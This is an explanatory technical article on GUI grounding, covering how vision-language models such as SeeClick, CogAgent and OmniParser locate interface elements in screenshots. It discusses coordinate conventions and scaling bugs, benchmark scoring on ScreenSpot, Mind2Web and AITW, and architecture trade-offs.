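# GUI grounding models: how vision-language models turn screenshots into clicks

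## What does it mean to find an interface element from a screenshot?

GUI grounding is the task of finding the place on a screen that a written instruction refers to, using only a screenshot. A graphical user interface (GUI) is the set of windows, buttons, menus and icons that people use to operate software. Given a screenshot of an email program and the words "attach a file", a grounding model returns a position on the paperclip icon, and an ordinary program can then move the mouse there and click. Most grounding models are vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text.

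Computer-use agents need to find interface elements. These programs carry out a job by clicking, typing and scrolling through the same interface a person would use. They can work with software that offers no programming interface, but nearly every step depends on finding the right spot on the screen. CogAgent (December 2023), OmniParser (2024) and ShowUI (2024) were early and influential attempts to solve the problem with VLMs. The systems of 2025 and 2026 are more accurate but use many of the same techniques.

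### The task as a function

Li, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *GoClick*, write grounding as a function:

*c* = *g*(*I*, *L*; *φ*)

Here *I* is the screenshot, *L* the instruction, *φ* the model's learned parameters, and *c* the answer. The answer can be a point (*x*, *y*) or a bounding box, which is a rectangle that encloses the element. A box is given by the coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners. A click needs only a point, so a program that receives a box usually clicks its centre.

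*SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same task as the probability *p*(*y* | *s*, *x*) of location *y* given screenshot *s* and description *x*. Because a VLM produces text, Cheng and colleagues wrote each correct location as a short string, such as "click (0.49, 0.40)", and trained the model to give that string a higher probability, just as language models are trained to predict the next word.

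Li and colleagues list several ways an instruction can identify an element: by position ("the button at the top right"), appearance ("the blue submit button"), function ("the login field") or a mixture of these. They distinguish these instructions from agent tasks such as "Open the settings menu and enable dark mode", which take several actions on several screens. In that task, deciding to click the gear icon next is planning, and finding the icon on the screen is grounding. Kumbhar, Liao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Towards GUI Agents*, pairing each instruction with one action, although their model also outputs whether to click, hover or type.

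One of the SeeClick examples, "View the new album of Jony J", states a goal and leaves the model to infer which part of the screen opens the album. A grounding test therefore includes some inference about what controls do, but never more than one step.

### Why not look the element up?

The computer often already has a description of the interface. A browser builds the DOM (document object model), a tree of all the elements in a page's HTML. Browsers and operating systems also keep an accessibility tree, a structured list of what is on the screen, for screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind users. *Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025) lists what each entry in the macOS tree can hold: a name, a role such as "button", a description, a current value, a position, a size and any nested elements. With a complete tree, a program could look up the button named "Save", read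 its position and size, and click the middle.

Choosing an element from good structured data, where it exists, has been easier than finding it in a screenshot. Cheng and colleagues tested SeeClick on Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks from 137 real websites. On new tasks from familiar websites, SeeClick clicked the right element in 28.3% of steps using only the screenshot, while MindAct, which chooses among candidates from the page's HTML, chose correctly in 55.1%. Vision models have improved a great deal since then.

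Accessibility trees are often incomplete, inaccurate or missing. Muryn and colleagues inspected 452 randomly chosen macOS applications and found full accessibility data in 29.4%, partial data in 37.8% and none in 32.7%. Among the 99 most popular free applications, 36.4% had full data. These figures overstate the quality of the data, because the inspectors checked positions and groupings but not whether the descriptions had been filled in. A tree may also list elements that a pop-up now covers, or give boxes that have shifted away from their controls. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that collected training data across platforms, found that the macOS System Settings panel draws controls with no entry in the tree, and used OmniParser on the screenshots to recover them.

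Many phone interface elements also lack written descriptions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, counted how many of the Android elements that need a description have one. The share was 57.27% in AndroidControl, a dataset from 2024, and 27.21% for that dataset's input controls, such as text fields and switches. In Rico, a dataset from 2017, it was 17.74%, but the two datasets cover different apps, so comparing them can't establish a trend. Some of the elements without descriptions are probably decorative and don't need one, so these figures are lower bounds.

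The gaps exist partly because developers must often write this information by hand, and an app without it looks the same to a sighted user. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that highly rated apps in Rico had no better coverage than poorly rated ones, so leaving the information out does not seem to hurt an app's ratings.

Cheng and colleagues add two practical objections. HTML is very long, so a language model needs a lot of computation to process it, and it leaves out much of the layout and imagery that people rely on. Its format also differs between platforms, so an agent built on web pages does not transfer to Android. Screenshots have the same form on every platform, but the model has to recover from pixels the names, roles and positions that a good tree would have supplied.

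### From pixels to visual tokens

A VLM's vision encoder first cuts the screenshot into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the patch contains. A second component then merges neighbouring vectors, typically each block of two by two, into a single visual token. The language model generates its answer from these visual tokens and the tokens of the instruction.

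Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ShowUI*, give the arithmetic for a screenshot of 1344 by 756 pixels and patches 14 pixels wide:

- 1344 / 14 = 96 patches across, and 756 / 14 = 54 patches down
- 96 × 54 = 5,184 patches
- 5,184 / 4 = 1,296 visual tokens after the two-by-two merging

Each token therefore covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels, and the tokens form a grid of 48 columns and 27 rows. Merging reduces the work in a layer of full self-attention, which lets each token use information from all the others. That work grows with the square of the number of tokens, so with a quarter as many tokens, there are a sixteenth as many pairs to compare.

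Qwen2-VL, the Alibaba model on which Lin and colleagues built ShowUI, uses 14-pixel patches. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, uses 16-pixel patches, according to *VTCBench* (2025), so each merged token covers 32 by 32 pixels. The same screenshot, with its height rounded up to 768 pixels to fit the grid, becomes 42 × 24 = 1,008 tokens.

Older models had a stricter limit on image size. SeeClick's base model, Qwen-VL, accepted only images of 448 by 448 pixels, so a screen 1920 pixels wide had to shrink more than fourfold, leaving a 24-pixel icon less than 6 pixels wide. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) dropped the fixed size and converts larger images into more tokens. This preserves detail but takes more computation, so many systems still shrink large screenshots before the model receives them.

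### One click from start to finish

Suppose a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen shows a Save button, and the instruction is "save the document". The button's bounding box runs from (1500, 900) to (1580, 932), counting from the top-left corner, so the button is 80 pixels wide and 32 high.

The agent's software takes a screenshot and shrinks it to 1344 by 756, which multiplies both sides by 0.7. The button now runs from (1050, 630) to about (1106, 652). The vision encoder and the merger turn the image into 1,296 tokens, and the button overlaps six of them, in columns 38 to 40 and rows 23 and 24 of the token grid. Each of the six also covers some of the area around the button.

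The language model processes these tokens with the instruction and writes "(802, 848)". This model uses normalised coordinates, meaning positions relative to the size of the image, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The software converts them back to screen pixels:

- *x* = 802 / 1000 × 1920 = 1539.84, which rounds to 1540
- *y* = 848 / 1000 × 1080 = 915.84, which rounds to 916

The point (1540, 916) is the centre of the button. The software has the operating system move the pointer there, then press and release the left mouse button. In Python, the automation library PyAutoGUI does this with one call, `pyautogui.click(1540, 916)`. The operating system delivers the click to whatever control is under the pointer, and the agent takes a new screenshot to see what changed.

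The conversion didn't need the factor of 0.7, because a position expressed as a fraction of the width is the same in the small copy and on the real screen. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives much the same reason for replacing the pixel coordinates of Qwen2.5-VL with a 0-to-1000 scale. According to the report, the new scale copes better with varied image sizes and simplifies the processing afterwards.

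High-density displays can add one more conversion. On a Mac with a scale factor of 2, the screenshot has twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system for mouse events, so the software must halve the screenshot coordinates before it clicks.

### When the scales do not match

Models differ in what their numbers mean. *CutVerse* (2026), a benchmark of video and audio editing tasks, documents the settings for each agent it tested, and *LookAnything* (2026), a study of models that work out where people are looking, does the same for several VLM families. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) shows that some recent grounding models still write fractions between 0 and 1. The click on the Save button would look like this under each convention:

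| Convention | The same click | Model that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions from 0 to 1, two decimals | (0.80, 0.85) | SeeClick |
| Fractions from 0 to 1, three decimals | (0.802, 0.848) | POINTS-GUI-G |
| Scale of 0 to 999 | (801, 847) | Qwen3-VL |
| Scale of 0 to 1000 | (802, 848) | UI-TARS 1.5 |
| Scale of 0 to 1000, vertical position first | (848, 802) | Gemini |
| Pixels of a copy shrunk to 1280 × 720 | (1027, 611) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
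| Pixels of the image the model receives, here 1344 × 756 | (1078, 641) | Qwen2.5-VL |

All seven answers are correct, but each can miss the button if the software applies the wrong row. If the software reads (802, 848) as screen pixels, the click lands 738 pixels to the left of the button's centre. If it reads (1078, 641) as screen pixels, the click lands 462 pixels too far left and 275 too high. Swapping the two axes puts the click at (1628, 866), to the right of the button and above it. Confusing 999 with 1000 moves a click by less than 2 pixels on this screen, which rarely matters.

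Coordinate precision also limits which elements a model can point to. If the model gives horizontal positions as fractions of the screen width with two decimals, neighbouring positions on a 1920-pixel-wide screen are 19.2 pixels apart, so it cannot output any position inside an icon that spans pixels 1538 to 1554. A third decimal reduces the gap to about 2 pixels.

*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent that ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 1920 by 1080 screenshots. The agent used template code for a different model, which in effect treated the model's answers as pixel coordinates in the full-size screenshot. In the first full run, none of the 1,312 clicks fell to the right of *x* = 1440 or below *y* = 810. Han sent the model a test image with six markers at known positions and found that the provider's interface was shrinking each image to about 1440 by 810 before the model received it. As a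 result, every click was landing at three quarters of its intended coordinates.

Han fixed this by shrinking the screenshots before sending them and scaling the returned coordinates back up. On three targets, the agent's error fell from 122–189 pixels to 1–5. The new version, which also included other changes, completed 20 of 24 development tasks, up from 8. Han credits most of the gain to the rescaling, because misplaced clicks had kept the old agent looping until it ran out of steps.

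Errors of this kind are easy to make and hard to notice. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) reports that three commercial providers shrink large screenshots without warning, to different sizes. Jahin and Parvez had to rescale 1,297 of one Claude model's 1,581 answers on a standard benchmark. The software that receives the coordinates may also hide the problem. The click tool in *OpenGCUA* (2026), an open-source agent project, expects numbers from 0 to 1000 but treats a pair as raw pixels if either number exceeds 1000, and it raises no error. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, a model that wrongly answers in screen pixels would hit targets whose horizontal position exceeds 1000, which covers nearly the whole right half, and miss most of those further left. An evaluation that uses the wrong convention gives a low score to a model that found the right element, so when one model does surprisingly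 badly in a comparison, this is worth checking first.

### Click accuracy

The usual measure of grounding is click accuracy, which Cheng and colleagues define as the share of test items in which the predicted location falls inside the correct bounding box. For *N* items, where item *i* has the box (*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂) and the model predicts the point (*x̂*, *ŷ*):

accuracy = (number of items with *x*₁ ≤ *x̂* ≤ *x*₂ and *y*₁ ≤ *ŷ* ≤ *y*₂) / *N*

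If the model outputs a box, the evaluator uses its centre as the click point. Some tests are stricter. Kumbhar and colleagues, for example, also require the right type of action. The 80 × 32 pixel Save button covers 2,560 of the screen's 2,073,600 pixels, so a random click hits it about once in 800 tries.

The measure scores each click as simply right or wrong. A click at (1581, 916), which misses the Save button by one pixel, gets the same score as a click in the opposite corner. That is reasonable for an agent, since both clicks fail to save the document, but the score doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made. Cheng and colleagues found that most of SeeClick's wrong answers were close to the target, which suggests that the model had usually identified the right element but placed the point badly. For this reason, Jahin and Parvez also report a looser score, which accepts any point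 whose distance from the target's centre is at most twice the target's diagonal.

Click accuracy can also mark a sensible answer wrong. Lin and colleagues show a test screen with two places to sign in and the instruction "Sign in", but the answer key includes only one of them.

### ScreenSpot, and why icons are harder than text

Before 2024, tests of grounding relied mostly on a single Android dataset from 2017. Cheng and colleagues built ScreenSpot as a replacement, and they present it as the first realistic grounding benchmark to cover phones, desktops and the web. It has over 600 screenshots from iOS, Android, macOS, Windows and web pages, with over 1,200 instructions. Four annotators, all master's or doctoral students in computer science, captured screens as they routinely used common applications. They drew boxes around clickable elements that people use frequently and wrote an English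 command for each. The web pages came from WebArena, a test environment with shopping, forum, software development and tool sites.

These choices limit what we can conclude from a score. The interfaces are all in English, the applications are popular, and the targets are elements that four technically trained people thought worth clicking. Professional software with hundreds of tiny controls is mostly absent, and later benchmarks were designed to cover it.

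ScreenSpot's most useful design choice was to label every target as either text or an icon/widget. On desktop screens, SeeClick hit 72.2% of the text targets but only 30.0% of the icons and widgets. ShowUI narrowed the gap later the same year, hitting 76.3% and 61.1%.

If the instruction contains "Sign in" and a button carries the same words, the model mostly has to recognise the letters, which VLMs do well even before any training on interfaces. An icon has no letters, so the model has to connect a picture with a function. ShowUI did this when it chose a question mark symbol for "view help for email account", but for "Zoom in" it chose the icon for zooming out. Those two icons typically differ only in a small plus or minus sign.

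This is worse for small elements. An icon 24 pixels square, shrunk as in the Save example, covers about a third of the area of one visual token, so the same vector represents the icon, the background and perhaps the edge of the next icon. A text label is usually wide enough to span several tokens.

At least part of the difficulty with icons also comes from the training data. Web pages supply labelled text elements in huge numbers, while icons often have no written description, for the same reasons that accessibility trees have gaps. Lin and colleagues trained models on 22,000 web screenshots, once with all the elements and once without the plain text elements. Removing the plain text raised accuracy on desktop icons from 50.0% to 60.3% and on web icons from 52.9% to 62.1%, while accuracy on text fell by about two points or less.

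## How does CogAgent read small text and icons?

CogAgent was an early attempt to let a vision-language model see small labels and icons without making it very slow. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI released it in December 2023, when many VLMs still shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, too small for most text on a screen to be readable. *CogAgent* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the token counts for 14-pixel patches, which are 16 × 16 = 256 for a 224-pixel square and 80 × 80 = 6,400 for a 1120-pixel square. The larger image has 25 times as many tokens, so self-attention has 625 times as many pairs to compare.

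CogAgent has 18 billion parameters and builds on CogVLM, an earlier VLM from the same group. It keeps the 256 tokens and adds a way for the language model to look up details in the large image with little extra computation. At 224 pixels, objects and layout are still clear enough, and text loses the most detail. Models built only to read text in images also work with shorter vectors: Kosmos-2.5 and Pix2Struct use 1,536 numbers per vector, while general VLMs such as CogVLM use 4,096. From these two observations, Hong and colleagues inferred that a small component could handle the fine detail.

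### Two copies of one screenshot

CogAgent resizes each screenshot into two squares. The 224-pixel copy goes through a large vision encoder with 4.4 billion parameters, and the resulting 256 tokens are added to the instruction in the input of the decoder, the language model that writes the answer. The 1120-pixel copy goes through a much smaller encoder with 0.3 billion parameters. All 32 decoder layers can use the resulting 6,400 vectors, which are not added to the decoder's input sequence.

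The Save button from the previous section measures 80 by 32 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen. In the small copy it shrinks to about 9 by 7 pixels and touches two patches, so its label is unreadable. In the large copy it measures about 47 by 33 pixels and touches 16 patches. Because the large copy is square, the screen loses over 40% of its width and none of its height, and a 24-pixel icon becomes 14 pixels wide and 25 high.

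The decoder draws on the large copy through cross-attention, in which the tokens of one sequence collect information from another. Let *X* be the vectors that enter a decoder layer, one for each low-resolution image token and each text token, and let *H* be the 6,400 high-resolution vectors. The attention part of the layer then has two steps:

*X′* = MSA(norm(*X*)) + *X*

*Y* = MCA(norm(*X′*), *H*) + *X′*

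MSA is multi-head self-attention, MCA is multi-head cross-attention, and norm rescales the vectors to keep the numbers stable. In the first step, the image and text tokens exchange information, as in CogVLM. In the second, CogAgent compares each token with all 6,400 high-resolution vectors and gives it a weighted mixture of their contents. For this comparison, it projects the tokens and the vectors down to 1,024 numbers each, a quarter of the decoder's usual width.

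Each step adds its result to its input. If cross-attention added nothing, the layer would behave exactly as it did in CogVLM, so the new module only has to learn a correction to a model that already works.

### How much computation the design saves

Let *L* be the number of text tokens. If the decoder received all 6,400 image tokens directly, the cost of attention in each layer would be proportional to

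(6400 + *L*)² × 4096

With the cross-attention module, it is proportional to

(256 + *L*) × 6400 × 1024 + (256 + *L*)² × 4096

The first term is the cross-attention, which grows only linearly with the number of high-resolution vectors. The second is ordinary self-attention over the short sequence. Hong and colleagues show that self-attention over the full high-resolution sequence would take more than (6400 + *L*) / (256 + *L*) times as much computation as the two terms combined.

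For *L* = 512, this lower bound is 6912 / 768 = 9. The full formulas give about 196 billion units of work without the module and 7.4 billion with it. This ratio of 26 agrees with the paper's figure of more than 25 for the early stages of training. Longer texts reduce the saving.

Attention is only part of the computation, so the whole model speeds up by less. Hong and colleagues found that at 1120 pixels, the original CogVLM structure can need over ten times as many arithmetic operations as the version with the module. They also trained test versions, for fewer iterations than the final model, to see how much the extra resolution helped. In the table below, DocVQA is a set of questions about images of documents, and Mind2Web is the set of recorded web tasks from the previous section.

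| Image input | DocVQA score | Mind2Web steps correct | Trillion operations per pass | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels, no module | 28.6 | 34.6% | 7.77 | 2.36 |
| 490 pixels, no module | 57.6 | 40.7% | 29.14 | 6.43 |
| 224 pixels, module at 756 | 62.3 | 40.7% | 10.08 | 3.57 |
| 224 pixels, module at 1120 | 74.1 | 41.4% | 12.56 | 5.17 |

The module at 1120 pixels needs 43% of the operations of the plain 490-pixel model but 80% of its training time, so it saves less time than computation. It improves reading a great deal, and the gap between the two models on DocVQA is almost as wide if we use the score of 59.8 that the paper gives elsewhere for the 490-pixel model. On Mind2Web, going from 490 to 1120 pixels added less than one point.

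One possible reason is the shape of Mind2Web's screenshots. Cheng and colleagues note that the raw images capture whole pages, for example 1920 by 12,000 pixels, and they cropped each one to 1920 by 1080 for their own tests. Unless Hong and colleagues did something similar, a page that long would shrink to less than a tenth of its height even in the large copy, and its text would be unreadable.

### Training from easy to hard

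Pre-training ran for 60,000 iterations with a batch size of 4,608. For the first 20,000, Hong and colleagues trained only the new module, which has 646 million parameters, or 3.5% of the model. For the remaining 40,000, they also trained CogVLM's "visual expert", a separate set of weights that each decoder layer applies to image tokens.

CogAgent's training material became progressively harder. Training began with image captions and easy text recognition, which used 80 million synthetic images of printed text and 18 million natural images containing text. Academic documents came next, then images with boxes around the objects their captions mention, and finally web screenshots from CCS400K, a dataset the group built. In preliminary experiments, this order made training converge faster and more steadily.

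The web and box data mattered far more for web tasks than resolution did. In the test versions, adding this data raised the share of correct Mind2Web steps from 41.4% to 54.2%, but raised the DocVQA score only from 74.1 to 76.4.

Fine-tuning then ran for 10,000 iterations with all parameters trainable. It used public question-answering datasets, over 2,000 hand-labelled phone and computer screenshots, and recorded tasks from Mind2Web and AITW, a dataset of Android use. GPT-4 turned these tasks into questions and answers. For Mind2Web, GPT-4 received the person's remaining actions, with instructions to write a plan as if it did not know them. CogAgent's answers can therefore include a plan and a next action, with a bounding box whose coordinates run from 0 to 999.

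### Mind2Web, with and without fine-tuning

Mind2Web tests whether a model can predict what a person did next on a real website. The model receives a task, the current page and the actions so far. A step counts as correct only if both the element and the operation (click, type or select) match the recording. *Mind2Web* (2023) defines three test sets: 252 new tasks on websites in the training data, 177 tasks on new websites, and 912 tasks from two subject areas, Information and Service, that are not in the training data.

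Hong and colleagues fine-tuned CogAgent on the training set and compared it with language models that read a cleaned version of the page's HTML. CogAgent got 62.3% of steps right on new tasks, 54.0% on new websites and 59.4% on new subject areas. LLaMA2-70B, a text model nearly four times as large that they fine-tuned for the same test, got 55.8%, 51.6% and 55.7%. CogAgent's gains were 6.5, 2.4 and 3.7 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative increases of 11.6%, 4.7% and 6.6%. GPT-4 scored 26% to 36%, but it had seen only a few examples.

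The test was also easier than finding an element on a bare screen. CogAgent's input was a screenshot, but under the benchmark's original procedure, the models chose the target from a list of up to 50 candidates that a separate model had selected from the page's HTML.

Other papers report far lower scores for CogAgent. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), which introduced the web agent SeeAct, used a version of CogAgent that was not fine-tuned on Mind2Web as its example of a model that outputs coordinates directly. *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reprinted the scores and named the untuned checkpoint in its appendix. *AdaptAgent* (2024), a study of learning from a few human demonstrations, included a baseline version of CogAgent fine-tuned on the full Mind2Web training set.

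| Who ran CogAgent | Fine-tuned on Mind2Web | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Yes | 62.3% | 54.0% | 59.4% |
| *AdaptAgent* | Yes | 54.4% | 47.1% | 55.7% |
| *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* | No | 17.6% | 13.4% | 15.5% |

The AdaptAgent baseline came within 4 to 8 points of the original result, so fine-tuning probably explains most of the gap. The improvement was mainly in choosing the element. On new tasks, the untuned model picked the right element in 22.4% of steps and the AdaptAgent baseline in 59.5%, while the operation score rose only from 53.0 to 63.2. Choosing the right element here also requires predicting which of several reasonable actions the annotator took, and fine-tuning teaches a model those habits. The untuned model also had no candidate list to choose from. How much each difference contributed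 is unclear, but the low scores are a poor measure of how well CogAgent locates a specified element.

Even after fine-tuning, the AdaptAgent baseline completed only 12% to 15% of tasks, because a single wrong step fails the task.

### AITW and its generous scoring

AITW (Android in the Wild) contains 715,000 recorded episodes of people carrying out about 30,000 instructions on Android phones. The model receives the goal, the earlier actions and a screenshot, and must predict the next action, including where to tap. Hong and colleagues trained one model on all five parts of the dataset, using only a tenth of the Google apps part because it is much larger than the others. CogAgent scored 76.88%, against 74.27% for Auto-UI, the best earlier model that worked from screenshots. A LLaMA2-7B model that received a text description of the screen scored 28.40%.

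CogAgent beat Auto-UI by 8.9 points on the part called "Single" but trailed it by 2.9 points on "General". The overall score is the plain average of the five parts, so "Single" accounts for about two thirds of CogAgent's overall lead. "Single" also has the shortest tasks. Based on counts in *CoCo-Agent* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2024), its episodes average about three screens, compared with eight to thirteen in the other parts.

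Hong and colleagues also checked a sample of the answers the benchmark marked wrong and judged 42% of them to be valid alternatives, such as searching from the Google app instead of the home screen's search bar. If the same share of all the errors were valid, CogAgent's true score would be about 87%, but rival models' scores would presumably rise too.

A more serious problem, found by Cheng and colleagues, is that instructions in the test set also appear in the training set, with about 20 similar recordings for each instruction. Their own model, SeeClick, scored 76.2% on this original split, almost the same as CogAgent, but 59.3% on a new split with no shared instructions. The new split also had much less training data, so memorised instructions explain only part of the drop. CogAgent's score comes from the original split and probably overstates how well it would handle new requests.

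CoCo-Agent soon passed CogAgent on the original split, scoring 79.05%. It used an ordinary CLIP image encoder with no high-resolution branch. Ma and colleagues instead ran separate text recognition software on the screenshot and gave the model a list of the items the software found and their positions. On this benchmark, a list of recognised text was at least as useful as a sharper image.

### Why ScreenSpot gave 47.4%

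CogAgent's result was much less impressive on ScreenSpot, the grounding benchmark from the previous section. It hit 47.4% of the targets, while SeeClick, which has about half as many parameters, hit 53.4%. *Foundations and Recent Trends in Multimodal Mobile Agents* (2024), a survey, interprets the contrast with AITW as a sign of a possible weakness in grounding.

ScreenSpot judges clicks more strictly than AITW, though. Ma and colleagues explain that AITW accepts a tap if it lands in the same element as the recorded tap, or within 14% of the screen's size of the recorded tap. A ScreenSpot click must land inside the target's box. A model that clicks near the right element but often misses it can therefore do well on AITW and badly on ScreenSpot. Hong and colleagues list imprecise coordinates as a shortcoming of CogAgent.

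CogAgent's errors on ScreenSpot are mostly on icons:

| Targets | CogAgent | SeeClick |
|---|---|---|
| Phone text | 67.0% | 78.0% |
| Phone icons and widgets | 24.0% | 52.0% |
| Desktop text | 74.2% | 72.2% |
| Desktop icons and widgets | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Web text | 70.4% | 55.7% |
| Web icons and widgets | 28.6% | 32.5% |

CogAgent beat SeeClick on desktop and web text. Cheng and colleagues suggest that SeeClick's lower resolution and much smaller training set may explain this. SeeClick still scored higher overall, and phone icons account for over three quarters of its lead. Higher resolution helps a model read labels, but it doesn't teach the model what unlabelled icons do. SeeClick's advantage seems most likely to come from its training on 100,000 written descriptions of phone interface elements, such as "play music" for a play button.

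The prompt may also have lowered CogAgent's score. Cheng and colleagues used prompts from CogAgent's official set, such as "What steps do I need to take to <instruction>? (with grounding)". This is a question about a procedure, while each ScreenSpot item requires only one location.

### What replaced the cross-attention branch

The same group soon dropped the cross-attention design. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *CogVLM2* that merging each two-by-two block of image tokens with a small convolution layer after the encoder caused almost no loss in performance. This reduces an image of 1120 by 1120 pixels from 6,400 tokens to 1,600, which the decoder can process directly. Of the six models the paper compares, only CogAgent uses cross-attention.

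Merging removes most of the computation that the branch was built to avoid. By the attention formula above, with 512 text tokens, 1,600 image tokens take about 18 billion units of work, which is 2.5 times as much as CogAgent's module requires but less than a tenth of what 6,400 tokens would take. In exchange, the model no longer needs a second encoder or an extra attention step in every layer, and a single large encoder processes the detailed image.

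CogAgent-9B-20241220, the new version Zhipu AI released in December 2024, works this way. According to ZhipuAI's *CogAgent* model card, it builds on GLM-4V-9B, one of the models in the CogVLM2 paper, and already runs in the company's GLM-PC product. It has 13.9 billion parameters in total and accepts instructions in English and Chinese. For each step, it can return a description of the action, a bounding box, the element type and a flag for sensitive operations.

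The project's README, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, confirms the figure of 1,600 tokens per image. It also reports that the new model scored higher on ScreenSpot than commercial and open models of the time, including GPT-4o paired with a separate grounding model. On OSWorld, a test of multi-step computer tasks, it scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o with a grounding model.

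Several major model families have since adopted merged tokens too. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes Zhipu's later models as an encoder, an adapter and a decoder, with no separate high-resolution branch. According to the token formulas in *VTCBench*, GLM-4.1V and Kimi-VL merge each two-by-two block of image patches into one token, as the Qwen models do. Qwen3-VL turns a 1120 by 1120 pixel image into 1,225 tokens.

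## How does OmniParser pick an element without predicting coordinates?

OmniParser, which Microsoft researchers published in August 2024, uses small specialised models to find and number the elements on the screen. A general VLM then picks an element by answering with its number. Unlike CogAgent, which was trained to write coordinates, the VLM doesn't need to write any.

This suited GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading VLM at the time, which could describe a screen well but was bad at locating things on it. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* tested a web agent, SeeAct, in which GPT-4V first describes the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. SeeAct completed 51.1% of 90 tasks on live websites when people turned these descriptions into clicks by hand, and 37.8% with the best automatic method. On ScreenSpot, where the model has to give the location itself,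 GPT-4V averaged 16.2% accuracy.

### Set-of-Mark: numbers drawn on the image

*Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around this weakness. A segmentation model divides the picture into regions, and a program draws a number on each one. GPT-4V receives the marked picture and answers with a number, and the program looks up the region with that number.

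Yang and colleagues tested this on 177 descriptions of objects in photographs, such as "the laptop behind the beer bottle". An answer counted as correct if the area its box shared with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered (an intersection over union, or IoU, of at least 0.5). GPT-4V scored 25.7% when it wrote box coordinates and 86.4% when it chose marks. Yang and colleagues do not know why marks worked so well, but suspect that GPT-4V had learned from labelled figures and charts. Two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, could hardly interpret the marks. Newer models still did much better choosing marks than predicting coordinates in *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark built on a bomb-defusal video game.

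Marks worked much worse on web pages. SeeAct drew boxes around up to 50 candidate elements, using exact positions from the page's HTML, and put a label at the bottom left of each box. GPT-4V got 14% to 24% of Mind2Web steps right this way, compared with 62% to 65% when people interpreted its descriptions. The researchers examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V described the right action but chose the wrong label. In 54 of them, the element it described had no box, and GPT-4V made up a label instead of answering "NA". In the other 46, it found the right box but gave the wrong label.

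SeeAct's marks also required the page's HTML, so the method worked only in browsers. Lu and colleagues built OmniParser to draw the marks from the screenshot alone, on any platform.

### From screenshot to numbered list

OmniParser processes a screenshot in six steps:

1. A detector finds regions that look clickable. It is a version of YOLOv8, a fast network that outputs boxes around objects, fine-tuned on about 67,000 web screenshots with boxes from the DOM.
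2. Text recognition software finds the text on the screen and returns a box for each piece.
3. OmniParser merges the two sets of boxes and removes those that overlap by more than 90%, which cuts down on duplicates.
4. It writes a unique number next to each remaining box, in a position that covers as little as possible of the other boxes.
5. A captioning model, which writes text about images, describes what each icon does. For a text box, the recognised text serves as the description.
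6. GPT-4V receives the task, the numbered screenshot and the list of descriptions, and returns one number.

Suppose the Save button from the earlier example gets number 17. GPT-4V answers "17", and the program looks up button 17's box, which runs from (1500, 900) to (1580, 932), and clicks its centre, (1540, 916). GPT-4V never writes a coordinate, so the software can't apply the wrong coordinate scale to its answer.

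The captioning model is a fine-tuned version of BLIP-2, an older image description model. Before fine-tuning, BLIP-2 mostly described what an icon looked like. It described one app icon as "an iphone app with an image of a flower". After fine-tuning, it described the same icon as "Photos, a photo-sharing application."

### What the descriptions add

Lu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4V struggled because it had to work out what every icon meant and choose an action at the same time. They tested this with SeeAssign, a set of 112 hand-written tasks on phone, desktop and web screenshots where OmniParser had already put numbered boxes around the elements. Every task refers to an element that has a box, so the test measures only whether GPT-4V picks the right number. The task counts below are calculated from the shares the paper reports.

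| Boxes on the screen | Tasks | Correct without descriptions | Correct with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 23 | 91.3% | 100% |
| 10 to 40 | 39 | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| More than 40 | 50 | 62.0% | 90.0% |
| All | 112 | 70.5% | 93.8% |

The descriptions cut the number of errors from 33 to 7. They helped most on crowded screens, where GPT-4V otherwise has to match dozens of small pictures with dozens of numbers. With the list, it can often match words in the task with words in a description.

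### ScreenSpot

On ScreenSpot, OmniParser also has to find the elements. Lu and colleagues tested three versions, two of which used Grounding DINO, a general-purpose object detector, instead of the detector they had trained on web pages.

| Targets | GPT-4V alone | Marks from Grounding DINO | With descriptions added | With descriptions and the trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone text | 22.6% | 92.7% | 94.8% | 93.9% |
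| Phone icons and widgets | 24.5% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 57.0% |
| Desktop text | 20.2% | 64.9% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Desktop icons and widgets | 11.8% | 26.3% | 44.9% | 63.6% |
| Web text | 9.2% | 77.3% | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Web icons and widgets | 8.8% | 39.7% | 45.1% | 51.0% |
| Average | 16.2% | 58.4% | 68.7% | 73.0% |

Marks alone added 42 points, descriptions added another 10, and the trained detector added 4 more. Desktop icons gained the most from the last two changes, rising from 26.3% to 63.6%. The trained detector made almost no difference to text, which the text recognition software already finds.

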